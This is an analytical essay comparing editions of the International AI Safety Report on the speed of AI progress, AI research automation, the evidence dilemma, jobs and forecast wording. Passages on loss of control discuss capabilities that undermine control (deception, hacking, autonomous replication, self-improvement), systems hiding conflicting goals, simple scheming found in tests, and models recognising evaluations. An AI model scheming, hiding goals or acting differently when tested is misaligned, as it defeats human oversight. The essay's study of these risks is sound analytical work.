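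Some arithmetic helps explain why even the experts gave only 20%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Tripling the pace would mean fitting three years of this growth, about 3,400-fold, into one. If training compute still grew only fivefold that year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 675-fold, which would take almost six years at the usual rate. AI would therefore have to speed up algorithmic progress about sixfold. That could happen if very large numbers of AI systems replaced human researchers, but the productivity gains measured so far are far smaller.

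The benchmark is *RE-Bench*, and the edition again misreports its time limits as task lengths. Bengio and colleagues called the overall evidence mixed. They added that *RE-Bench* leaves out the often ambiguous goals of real AI research and the long time it can take to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

### What could speed the loop up or hold it back

Bengio and colleagues stated the argument for a feedback loop more directly than in any earlier document in the series. They wrote that if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". The pilot study asked only about a tripling, so its forecasts give little idea of how likely this larger acceleration is.

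Hobbs and colleagues described in more detail how AI could contribute. It might find new algorithms by itself, or help human engineers run experiments faster and so test more ideas. It could also produce training data for future reasoning models.

Their main reasons for doubt were that compute or energy might run short, that new ideas might become harder to find, and that AI still struggled to solve problems unlike those in its training data. A compute shortage would matter more if good ideas work only at large scale. One analysis they cite found that the most important recent innovations help large models a lot but small models little or not at all. If this is generally true, a million automated researchers running only small experiments could miss the next major advance, and a company would still need expensive training runs to find it. Another analysis concluded that limited compute is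 unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The possible strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on which analysis is right.

By one estimate, algorithms accounted for 5% to 40% of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023, and growth in compute, data and model size accounted for the rest. This suggests that speeding up algorithmic research alone would have had a limited effect. But people were doing that research, and the estimate covers a period before reasoning models, so it doesn't settle how much automating AI research would speed up progress.

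Bengio and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about whether AI research automation could dramatically accelerate progress in the coming decade, and that "some have hypothesised" that full automation would do so. They did not say how many experts held each view, or what evidence would change the experts' minds. They cited two Epoch AI essays for the possibility that large experiments would cause delays. Anson Ho, a member of the report's writing group, co-wrote one of them, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

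The February 2026 edition advised policymakers to plan for several scenarios and to monitor real-world tests of AI, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of capability. It did not suggest measuring how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own researchers. Faster algorithmic innovation could be a sign of such a speedup, but it could also come from more staff, more compute or a lucky discovery.

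### After February 2026

No later key update is known. An Australian government page revised in June 2026 still described Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update as the second of two since the January 2025 edition.

Bengio also helped produce another assessment that year, as co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers AI's scientific development and likely course, as well as its effects on culture, human rights and the economy. The panel is separate from the International AI Safety Report, but the scope of the February edition was deliberately narrowed to complement the panel's work.

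## How the pace of progress enters the report's account of risk

The editions discuss the consequences of fast progress mainly in their chapters on risk, where they relate speed to whether people can keep control of AI, when governments should act and what happens to jobs.

### AI research automation and loss of control

Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. All three editions conclude that the AI systems of their day were not capable enough to cause this, and report sharp disagreement about whether later systems could. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that the concern had become more prominent partly because some researchers expected sufficiently advanced AI agents sooner than before.

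Bengio listed four capabilities that could "disproportionately increase" the risk: exploiting software vulnerabilities, persuading people, automating AI research, and replicating autonomously (a system copying itself to new computers). All four were still limited in 2024. Hacking could clearly help a system escape control, but the connection with AI research is less obvious, and Bengio did not explain it. He referred readers to the chapters on hacking, disinformation and science for details of how far the capabilities had come, but not to his own paragraph on AI research automation.

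The January 2025 edition has a longer list of ten "control-undermining capabilities". One is "AI development", the ability to modify itself or build more capable AI systems. According to the caption, AI development can enable other capabilities on the list. For example, a system that was bad at deception and hacking but good at AI research could build a successor that was good at all three, so low scores on the other nine capabilities would be less reassuring.

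According to Bengio, OpenAI ran or commissioned tests of all ten capabilities before releasing its o1 models, and the tests found rudimentary versions of several. He quoted results on simple scheming and on inferring what people believe. The evidence on AI research is in a different chapter, which reports that o1-preview made partial progress on two of seven tasks.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cut the list to seven capabilities and left out AI development. They called the list non-exhaustive, so they had not necessarily changed their minds. Later in the chapter, they wrote that AI had made progress in capabilities related to automating AI research, which "can accelerate loss of control scenarios". This could mean that dangerous systems would arrive sooner, or that a loss of control would unfold faster. The first reading fits better because they refer readers to the forecasting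 section, which is about faster progress. But that section's only test of AI research skills is *RE-Bench*, which the January 2025 edition had already used, so the section does not document the progress they mention.

The February 2026 edition also contains the basis for an argument that automating AI research could increase the risk of losing control even if it did not speed up progress. Bengio and colleagues wrote that losing control requires a capable system, a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They listed AI research among the sensitive settings where competition could affect how companies deploy AI, and warned that companies may face pressure to spend less on safeguards. They did not explain why AI research is sensitive, but their general criteria include access to computing resources and permission to run code. A customer service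 chatbot needs much less access than an agent that conducts experiments at an AI company, which needs both and may also have access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

### What extremely rapid progress would change

In January 2025, Bengio connected loss of control to the three speeds of progress in the forecasting section. He could not rule out AI developing the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely if progress was slower.

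This passage states more clearly than any other in the three editions what depends on the speed of progress. It doesn't define the speeds, so a government could not check which one applied. But it helps explain why experts disagreed. Bengio reported that some considered loss of control likely within several years. If he was right about the slower speeds, those experts must have expected extremely rapid progress, and their dispute with the sceptics was partly about forecasting.

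Even extremely rapid progress would not necessarily lead to a loss of control. A capable system would also have to use its abilities against people, and better safeguards would make this harder. Bengio noted that AI progress could improve AI oversight, and that AI could already help people give more accurate feedback during training. The risk therefore depends on how fast capabilities improve compared with safeguards. He was concerned that the safety work might take a long time. If progress were extremely rapid and AI systems often hid goals that conflicted with people's intentions, waiting for clear evidence of danger might leave too little time to solve the technical problems. A feedback loop in AI research could create this situation, unless automated researchers also sped up the safety work.

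In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped the statement about extremely rapid progress and wrote only that it was uncertain when the relevant capabilities might reach dangerous levels. Their forecasting section describes four paths to 2030 in much more detail than the earlier edition described its speeds of progress, but the chapter on loss of control does not use them. On the fastest path, AI systems work autonomously towards broad strategic goals, so they would have the long-term planning ability that the chapter described as missing in 2025. It is less clear whether systems that complete month-long projects under human direction would be dangerous. Readers therefore learn less from the 2026 edition than from the earlier one about which paths could lead to a loss of control.

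The chapter includes one measure of speed, the doubling of time horizons every seven months. Bengio and colleagues described this as growth in how long agents can operate autonomously. But time horizons measure how long tasks take people, and an agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. The trend is therefore weaker evidence about sustained operation than their description suggests.

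### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar timing problem with less extreme risks. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that regulators can struggle to keep up with AI, and that a new rule may be outdated by the time it takes effect. The January 2025 edition develops this into the evidence dilemma.

The International AI Safety Report notes that some risks emerge in leaps. Bengio gave the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that based its rules on the previous year's cases would have seen no reason to act until cheating was common. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable preparation becomes. But preparation has to start while the evidence is incomplete and nobody knows whether the risk will emerge or already has. Early measures may therefore prove ineffective or unnecessary,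 but waiting may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to limit the harm.

As an invented example, suppose it takes one year from the first signs of a risk to gather convincing evidence, and another two years to pass a law.

| Time from first signs to widespread harm | If the government waits for convincing evidence | Latest start for a law to arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | The law arrives 2 years early | 3 years after the first signs |
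| 1 year | The law arrives 2 years late | 1 year before the first signs |

When progress is faster, waiting allows more harm to occur before the law takes effect. Acting early also becomes riskier because the government has to decide with less evidence, perhaps about systems that do not exist yet, so it is more likely to choose the wrong measure. Even a good measure becomes outdated sooner. For example, Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but inference scaling lets developers improve capabilities without using more training compute.

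Cheating is a relatively mild example, because schools can change their exams. Other mistakes are harder to undo. For instance, nobody can recall all the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them. The cheating example also illustrates only one side of the dilemma, since cheating did become widespread, and Bengio did not give an example of a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

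In the Chair's note on o3, Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the report's writers assessed its risks. He added that no information confirmed or ruled out major new risks from o3.

One possible response is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Without that evidence, the release has to wait, so the public does not bear the risk in the meantime. In the interim report, Bengio considered this approach suitable for both slow and rapid progress, because safety is easier to demonstrate for less capable models. But it depends on reliable tests, which had become harder to conduct by 2026 because models more often recognised that they were being tested.

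The February 2026 edition gives the dilemma a larger role. Bengio and colleagues described the aim of the whole report as helping policymakers to navigate it. They wrote that acting early could be "ineffective or even harmful" and could entrench policies that do not work, whereas the January 2025 edition had warned only of ineffective or unnecessary measures. They also wrote that waiting could leave society vulnerable, but no longer that it could make mitigation impossible. The new edition therefore gives somewhat more weight to the danger of acting too early.

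Bengio and colleagues also dropped the cheating example and put less emphasis on sudden leaps. They attributed the dilemma mainly to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies keep private. If they are right, a moderate slowdown in AI progress would not remove the dilemma, because evidence could still arrive too late. This is particularly true of AI research automation, where AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

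### Jobs and wages

In the labour chapter of the interim report, Bengio reported "some support" for the possibility of extremely rapid advances, but only a little economic research on what would follow if AI matched human experts at almost everything. That research assumed AI could do nearly all knowledge work more cheaply than people, and found that wages could collapse in many sectors and unemployment could become severe. Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human or people want to keep control of certain decisions.

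Bengio added that economists considered such extreme scenarios "relatively fringe", but he cited no source. An economist might hold that view either from doubt that AI will become so capable or from confidence that new jobs would appear even if it did. The first reason is a prediction about technology, on which economists have no special expertise, so the remark is less reassuring than it sounds, especially as the same chapter reported support for extremely rapid advances.

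Neither later edition repeated this judgement. In January 2025, Bengio called the claim that AI could largely eliminate the availability of work "controversial". A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some economists predicted modest effects while others argued that AI could greatly reduce wages and employment if it surpassed people at nearly all tasks. They did not say which view was more common. None of the labour chapters reports a survey of economists on the question, so it is unclear whether economists' opinions had changed or only the writers' description of them.

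The later editions explain more fully why speed matters. Bengio wrote that AI is likely to affect wages incrementally if it improves gradually over several decades, but that rapid improvements could cause sudden wage cuts and force people to change jobs within a decade. He cited studies of earlier job losses in which displaced workers earned 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, even after finding new work. Their risk of dying rose by 50% to 100% in the first year. A slower transition would give more people time to retrain or retire before they lost their jobs.

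Businesses do not adopt every new capability at once. One study that Bengio cited estimated that only 23% of the visual tasks AI could automate would be cost-effective to automate. Older technologies often took decades to spread through the economy. But AI may spread faster. Bengio and colleagues reported that 46% of American workers were using it by mid-2025, up from 30% about half a year earlier.

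By February 2026, studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect from AI on overall employment, though other studies had found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to it. These studies covered systems that could do only some tasks well, so they cannot show what would happen if AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people. Bengio and colleagues identified this as a main source of disagreement among economists. The speed of progress affects how long workers have to find other jobs, but whether enough jobs exist may depend on how capable AI eventually becomes.

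### Which speed the risk chapters assume

In the chapters on loss of control and jobs, Bengio and colleagues do not assume a particular speed of progress, but they generally expect AI to keep improving. In January 2025, for example, they wrote that increasingly capable agents "will likely" create significant new challenges for risk management. They consider a complete stall plausible in their forecasting section but hardly discuss it in these chapters. A report on risks can reasonably concentrate on faster progress, but a government that wanted to know which precautions would still be worthwhile after a stall would find little help in these chapters.

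The interim report's chapter on the environment relies more heavily on past trends. Bengio extends them to the end of the decade to calculate the energy needed for the largest training run, although in the forecasting section he doubted that scaling could continue for so long. This is consistent because the calculation is conditional on the trends continuing, but someone who read only the environmental chapter would not learn about the doubts. The calculation also concerns only compute, so energy use could grow quickly even if capabilities improved slowly.

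The editions also differ on whether governments should treat the pace of progress as something they can influence. In May 2024, Bengio described the challenge for policymakers as creating flexible regulation that keeps the pace of AI development and deployment "manageable from a public safety perspective". In the corresponding passage of January 2025, Bengio instead described regulation that is robust to technological change. Bengio and colleagues included slower deployment among the proposals for giving workers time to adapt, but this would limit how quickly businesses start using AI, not how quickly developers improve it.

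## How the wording and the confidence attached to it changed

The International AI Safety Report repeats many sentences from one edition to the next, so changes in wording stand out. The table compares short quotations from the five documents on four topics. A dash means the document does not address the topic.

| Document | Range of speeds | Further scaling | Sudden breakthroughs | AI research automation |
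|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" | "ongoing debate among experts" | "rare and unpredictable" | "might be deployed to automate and accelerate AI R&D" |
| Bengio, first full report, January 2025 | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | "likely feasible", but "not guaranteed" | "rare but cannot be ruled out" | "increasingly deployed to automate and accelerate AI research and development" |
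| Bengio, First Key Update, October 2025 | – | "Pre-training still remains important" | open question "when (or whether)" new techniques will fix current flaws | better mathematical reasoning helps with "AI research itself" |
| Bengio and colleagues, Second Key Update, November 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Bengio and colleagues, second full report, February 2026 | could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically" | "technically feasible until around 2030" | new approaches may "sidestep current bottlenecks" | "now routinely integrated into AI development workflows" |

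The wording may have changed because of new evidence, a change in the question being answered, or simple editing. The quotations alone do not show which.

### Changes in the forecasts

The three speeds stayed the same in the first two editions, but in January 2025 Bengio claimed that the available evidence supported them, as well as experts. He did have new evidence, including o1's test results and the studies of its errors. However, the January executive summary kept the interim report's statement that experts "variously support the possibility" of each speed, and didn't add that the evidence supports them too. The change looks more like editing than a new finding, because the writers would probably have rewritten the summary as well if they had learned much about the likely speed from the new results.

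The earlier editions discussed how fast AI would advance over the coming months and years. The February 2026 edition instead used four scenarios to describe what AI systems might be able to do in 2030. These are different questions, because AI could reach the same level in 2030 through steady progress or through two very fast years followed by a standstill. The scenarios also drew on new OECD research, so the change went beyond wording.

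New evidence changed the wording on scaling between the first two editions. "Ongoing debate" became "likely feasible" after Epoch AI estimated how much power, data and chip production would be available by 2030. The changes a year later were smaller. Bengio and colleagues kept the January edition's paragraph on chip production almost word for word, but in the main claim about feasibility they changed "until at least ca. 2030" to "until around 2030". The new wording allows for the trend ending a little sooner as well as lasting longer. Nothing in the surrounding text explains the difference, so it is probably only an editing change.

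The wording about energy became firmer for a better reason. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that energy shortages would probably not stop scaling before the end of the decade, "depending on investment and policy decisions". Bengio and colleagues later dropped this condition and cited an analysis of the power infrastructure that the United States was building.

The wording about the years after 2030 became weaker. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report said it was "more likely" that the current pace of scaling would become infeasible after the 2020s. A year later, it said that "some experts" expected resources to become harder to obtain. This replaced the writers' own judgement with the opinion of an unspecified number of experts, and the report mentioned no new evidence to explain the change.

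The wording about data shortages became more optimistic in 2025 and more cautious in 2026. In 2024, "some" believed that a shortage of text could slow scaling by 2030. In January 2025, the judgement was that there was "likely enough" data until 2030, and in 2026 a data bottleneck was a "possibility". The last two statements differ partly because they cover different data. The January 2025 judgement included images, video and other kinds of data, whereas the 2026 sentence is about high-quality text, for which Bengio and colleagues then described possible substitutes.

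The wording on sudden breakthroughs changed more than the content. "Rare and unpredictable" became "rare, and hard to predict" in the main text of the January 2025 edition, where Bengio added the reason that there is little data on such events. The new phrase "cannot be ruled out" comes from a statistical analysis of past improvements on AI benchmarks, which found suggestive evidence that sudden large improvements are unlikely but could not exclude them. A reader who remembers only that phrase could easily take it as a warning, even though the evidence favours gradual progress.

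In the forecasting section of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues no longer say that breakthroughs are rare. They now include breakthroughs in their scenarios and describe what one might do, but not how often to expect one.

### Present use and future speed

In the passages on AI research automation, claims about how much developers use AI in their work changed differently from claims about how much this will speed up progress.

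| Edition | Use of AI in AI research | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "used in areas related to AI R&D" | becomes "harder to predict" |
| January 2025 | "widely used in areas related to AI R&D" | "understudied" |
| February 2026 | "now routinely integrated" into developers' work | "unclear" |

The claims about use became firmer with each edition, but the change from "might be deployed" to "increasingly deployed" exaggerates how much happened in those eight months. In the same paragraph as "might be", Bengio had listed several ways AI researchers were already using language models, so the phrase was too weak from the start and part of the change is a correction.

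Bengio also had some evidence that use was growing, but it came from a survey of programmers in general, cited in a different section. "Routinely" has even less support, because Bengio and colleagues gave no source for it, although they did for some neighbouring claims. It is still probably accurate, because AI tools were common among professional developers by 2025, and the companies that build these tools are unlikely to use them less than other companies do.

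The claims about speed did not become firmer, and they may not soon. Anyone inside a company can see whether its researchers use AI, but measuring the effect on speed is harder because it requires knowing how fast the work would have gone without AI. Wider use of AI makes this comparison more difficult, as METR found in its second productivity trial.

The phrase "deployed to accelerate" also describes a purpose that developers may not have achieved. The ambiguity is clearest in the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the section on current capabilities that AI was "increasingly used to accelerate AI research itself", but in the executive summary they wrote that progress could accelerate dramatically "if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself". The two statements are compatible if developers were already using AI for this purpose but had not yet seen much of a speedup.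 A reader could still take the first to mean that AI was measurably accelerating research and the second to mean that it had not started to.

The apparent obstacles to automation also changed. The first two editions each list things that most experts agree AI cannot do. In 2024 the list included "developing entirely novel complex ideas". In January 2025 Bengio removed this item and added "independently executing long projects", such as research projects that take several days. Experts may merely have stopped agreeing that AI could not have novel ideas, or the writers may have wanted a clearer example, so the removal does not show that experts now thought it could. Long projects are easier to test because researchers can measure how long a task takes a person and whether an AI system completes it, while people will argue about whether an idea is entirely novel.

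### Four kinds of confidence language

Most of the words that express confidence in the editions belong to one of four groups.

| Kind | Examples | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of opinion | "some experts", "some have hypothesised" | At least a few experts hold the view |
| Possibility | "could", "plausible", "cannot be ruled out" | The probability is above zero |
| Likelihood | "likely feasible", "unlikely to prevent" | Which outcome the writers consider more probable |
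| Consensus | "broad consensus", "most experts agree", "little expert consensus" | Roughly how far experts agree |

The report's wording is least informative about how experts are divided when it uses vague counts such as "some experts", which could mean 5% of the field or 45%.

The International AI Safety Report uses likelihood words mostly for inputs such as power, chips and data. In January 2025, Bengio also wrote that existing training approaches would "likely extend model capabilities", but he described the size of the improvement as heavily debated. For the speed of progress itself, the report describes what could happen and how many experts hold a given view. This fits the available evidence, because analysts can estimate how many chips factories will produce by 2030, but nobody has a reliable way to predict from that number what models will be able to do.

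The reports mostly use the language of consensus about the present or about what researchers should study. In the interim report, Bengio found "broad expert agreement" that a better understanding of general-purpose AI should be a priority. In January 2025 he reported a "broad consensus" that it would help to know how rapidly capabilities will advance, though researchers disagreed about how rapid that advance would be. The main exception is the statement in the 2026 introduction that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which is compatible with any pace short of a complete stall.

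In the first two editions, Bengio wrote that there was "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues dropped the reference to consensus and wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The new wording sounds more certain, even though AI had become more capable in the meantime. However, they more plausibly changed it for brevity than because they had become more certain.

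The February 2026 edition also contains numerical probabilities, such as the 20% and 8% that METR's two groups of forecasters gave for a tripling of the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues neither adopted these forecasts nor gave their own.

None of the three sections on future capabilities defines "likely", "plausible" or "broad consensus". The section in the January 2025 edition lists key definitions, but they cover technical terms such as "synthetic data" and "emergent behaviour". The definitions in the First Key Update are also technical, and the interim report's glossary has no entry for "confidence" or "consensus".

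In the reference lists of the two key updates, an asterisk marks work published by an AI company, as well as preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. The asterisk indicates a possible conflict of interest but not how sure the writers are. In his note to the interim report, Bengio expected the next edition to be more explicit in some cases about "how compelling particular pieces of research are". The January edition does this in places, for example by noting "higher uncertainty" about the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, but it has no confidence scale that applies throughout.

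### The climate panel's scale

The IPCC, the climate panel whose work partly inspired the International AI Safety Report, defines each expression on its likelihood scale as a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high", according to *ClimateX* (2023), which tests whether language models can judge how confident climate experts are. The level depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The IPCC issued guidelines on communicating uncertainty in 2010, and a later analysis by Janzwood, which *ClimateX* cites, found that authors across IPCC reports had widely adopted the confidence scale.

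The January 2025 edition calls a 10,000-fold increase in training compute by 2030 "likely feasible", which one reader may take to mean a 55% chance and another 95%. If the edition used "likely" as the IPCC does, a government would know to allow for up to a one-in-three chance that the increase is not feasible. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier research on communicating risk, that people differ widely in how they interpret such words. Numbers alone would not solve the problem, because people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread them. Printing the word and the number together would help readers whether or not they are comfortable with numbers.

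The First Key Update includes only one forecast with both a confidence level and a date, and it comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency predicts that AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. The update has no comparable statement about the pace of AI progress.

A defined scale also makes it possible to check a whole set of forecasts. If the writers called 30 developments "likely" and only 12 happened, they would know they had been overconfident. Without a definition, they could say that "likely" had meant something weaker.

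Calibration would also make it harder for the writers to choose a word by feel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shortages of power, chips and data each have a 10% chance of stopping the scaling trend before 2030, independently of one another. The trend then has a 73% chance of continuing, which the IPCC would call likely. If each shortage has a 15% chance instead, the trend's chance of continuing falls to 61%, which is too low for "likely". The writers would have to decide how probable the low ends of Epoch AI's estimates are, which they can avoid by writing "likely feasible".

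The IPCC's system also has problems. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review of research on climate and finance, describes "likelihood" and "confidence" as major challenges in the panel's treatment of uncertainty. It cites Risbey and Kandlikar (2007), who examined how the panel's use of the two terms had changed, and Budescu and colleagues (2009), who proposed improvements. In 2020 the IPCC issued guidance on the word "risk" because authors had not been using it consistently enough.

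The likelihood scale would also be harder to apply to AI, because climate scientists can derive probabilities from physical models and long records, which AI forecasters lack. The confidence scale could still be used, since it requires only a judgement about the evidence and about agreement among experts. Bengio and colleagues already make both judgements about the feedback loop in AI research, finding little evidence and much disagreement. Any forecast of the loop's strength would have low or very low confidence on the IPCC's scale.

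### Is the range of speeds too wide?

Published criticism of the range itself is hard to find. Seoighe objected that the interim report was too negative in tone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* criticises the January 2025 edition's technical approach to safety, and argues that a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. But it calls the edition's main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative", and does not dispute the three speeds.

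The range is still arguably uninformative, because a forecast that allows for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress can hardly turn out to be wrong. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that events had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" of the previous edition. But nobody had defined "rapid", so a considerably smaller improvement could have fit the same description.

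The lack of probabilities also matters for decisions. A government might consider spending $1 billion on a precaution that prevents $10 billion of damage, but only if AI progress accelerates sharply. On average, the precaution pays off if the probability of acceleration is above 10%. If that means a tripling of the pace, METR's superforecasters put the probability below 10% and its AI experts put it above, so the two groups would give opposite advice. "Plausible" fits both forecasts, so it doesn't help the government choose between them.

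A reader who expects AI progress to stall may find the range too alarming because it gives dramatic acceleration equal treatment, while a reader who expects acceleration may find it too cautious because it gives space to a stall. Without probabilities, the report cannot show either reader that the balance is right.

The writers have given several reasons for keeping the range wide. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that "no agreed methodology exists to predict the pace of advancements". He added that scientific consensus was still forming, so in many cases the report "does not put forward confident views". The contributors disagreed on several questions about capabilities. A single forecast in all their names would have hidden this and been hard to reconcile with the rule that the writers must state where experts disagree.

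In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a practical reason when they recommended planning for several scenarios. Governments can underestimate capabilities that emerge quickly, or overreact to technical advances that turn out to have little practical use. A single forecast, if wrong, would encourage one of these mistakes. Bengio also seems to have accepted that the earlier range was too vague, since he wrote in his foreword that the new edition presents "more specific scenarios and forecasts" to help policymakers understand the possible outcomes.

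These are good reasons to give a wide range, but weaker reasons to leave out probabilities. In the interim report, Bengio left it to policymakers to decide how much caution to show towards uncertain risks, which is hard to do without some idea of how probable the risks are. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for probabilities on narrower questions despite the lack of an agreed method. The writers could ask every contributor how probable each scenario is and publish all the answers, which would show the disagreement more precisely than the phrase "some experts" does.

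The main danger is that readers would trust such numbers too much. METR's forecasts come from a small pilot study, but in the February 2026 edition they look as reliable as any other percentage. A separate confidence rating would reduce this danger, because readers who saw "20%, with low confidence" would know both what the forecasters expect and how little evidence supports it.

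## How the projections compare with events up to December 2026

Most forecasts in the International AI Safety Report concern 2030, but readers can already check a few. Two editions projected training compute for the end of 2026. The February 2026 edition extrapolated the length of tasks AI would be able to complete, and left open whether progress would stall, slow, continue or accelerate. It also described AI's effect on the speed of AI research as unclear. By December 2026 there was much more evidence on that question, some from inside AI companies.

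### Training compute

The compute projection is precise but hard to check, because developers rarely disclose how much compute their largest models used. The interim report's range of 40 to 100 times the largest training runs of 2023 equals 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The January 2025 edition's factor of 100 gives either the bottom or the top of that range, depending on the baseline.

One outside estimate puts the training compute of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, at around 10²⁷ operations. That is 50 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 and roughly in line with the long-run trend. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by December, inside the projected range. But the estimate is a guess based on Anthropic's total compute, and the interim report warned that such guesses could be wrong by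 a factor of five. The projection looks about right, but confidence in that judgment is low.

The projections for algorithmic efficiency, 3 to 20 times in the interim report and 27 times in January 2025, are even harder to check. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text, but Raschka (2026) wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would still like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than larger training runs.

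### Task length

The evidence on time horizons is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate on a new, harder set of tasks.

In March 2025 the horizon had been about one hour. Growing from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, so the horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average over those 20 months. This need not match METR's figure of 3.6 months, since it uses only two points, from different task sets. At the seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues extrapolated in February 2026, the horizon would have grown to only about seven hours.

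The OECD scenarios of Hobbs and colleagues start from the 137-minute time horizon that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. The table shows when each scenario would have reached 27 hours if the first doubling took seven months.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Date of a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | Never |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | August 2028 |
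| Progress continues | Seven months throughout | September 2027 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | June 2027 |

The best models reached that level by November 2026, earlier than even the fastest path projected. Part of this lead existed before the February edition was published, though. METR had already estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about five hours, which is longer than the stall scenario's horizon for 2030.

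Progress in 2026 looks less dramatic when measured from those five hours. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that continuing the 2019 to 2025 trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours to allow for the possibility that the trend had sped up. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But November's 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

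The February edition's own projection used an 80% success rate and implied a time horizon of 1.6 hours by the end of 2026 and 5.4 hours by the end of 2027. In 2025, the 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to 5.4 hours at 80%, and progress would be a year ahead of the projection, but the ratio may have changed.

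Long horizons are also much less certain than short ones. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a task takes a human expert, and the curve needs enough tasks of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set METR used until the autumn. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged that set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If people would finish the longest tasks faster than METR estimated, the horizons are too long.

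The older set includes problems from *RE-Bench*, which tests AI research engineering. Gains on *RE-Bench* therefore count towards the time horizon, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

A model also cannot necessarily do every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. METR compares its tasks with work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and people who know the project would often be faster.

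Models did much worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This failure is directly relevant to AI research automation, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that recent agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

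Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared them with data OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived them by converting scores on a general capability index, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If he is right, the February edition's warning that test tasks leave out the difficulties of real work was, if anything, too mild.

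### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to reason or follow instructions. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

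OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants AI developers to base shared safety standards on it, and he considered this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

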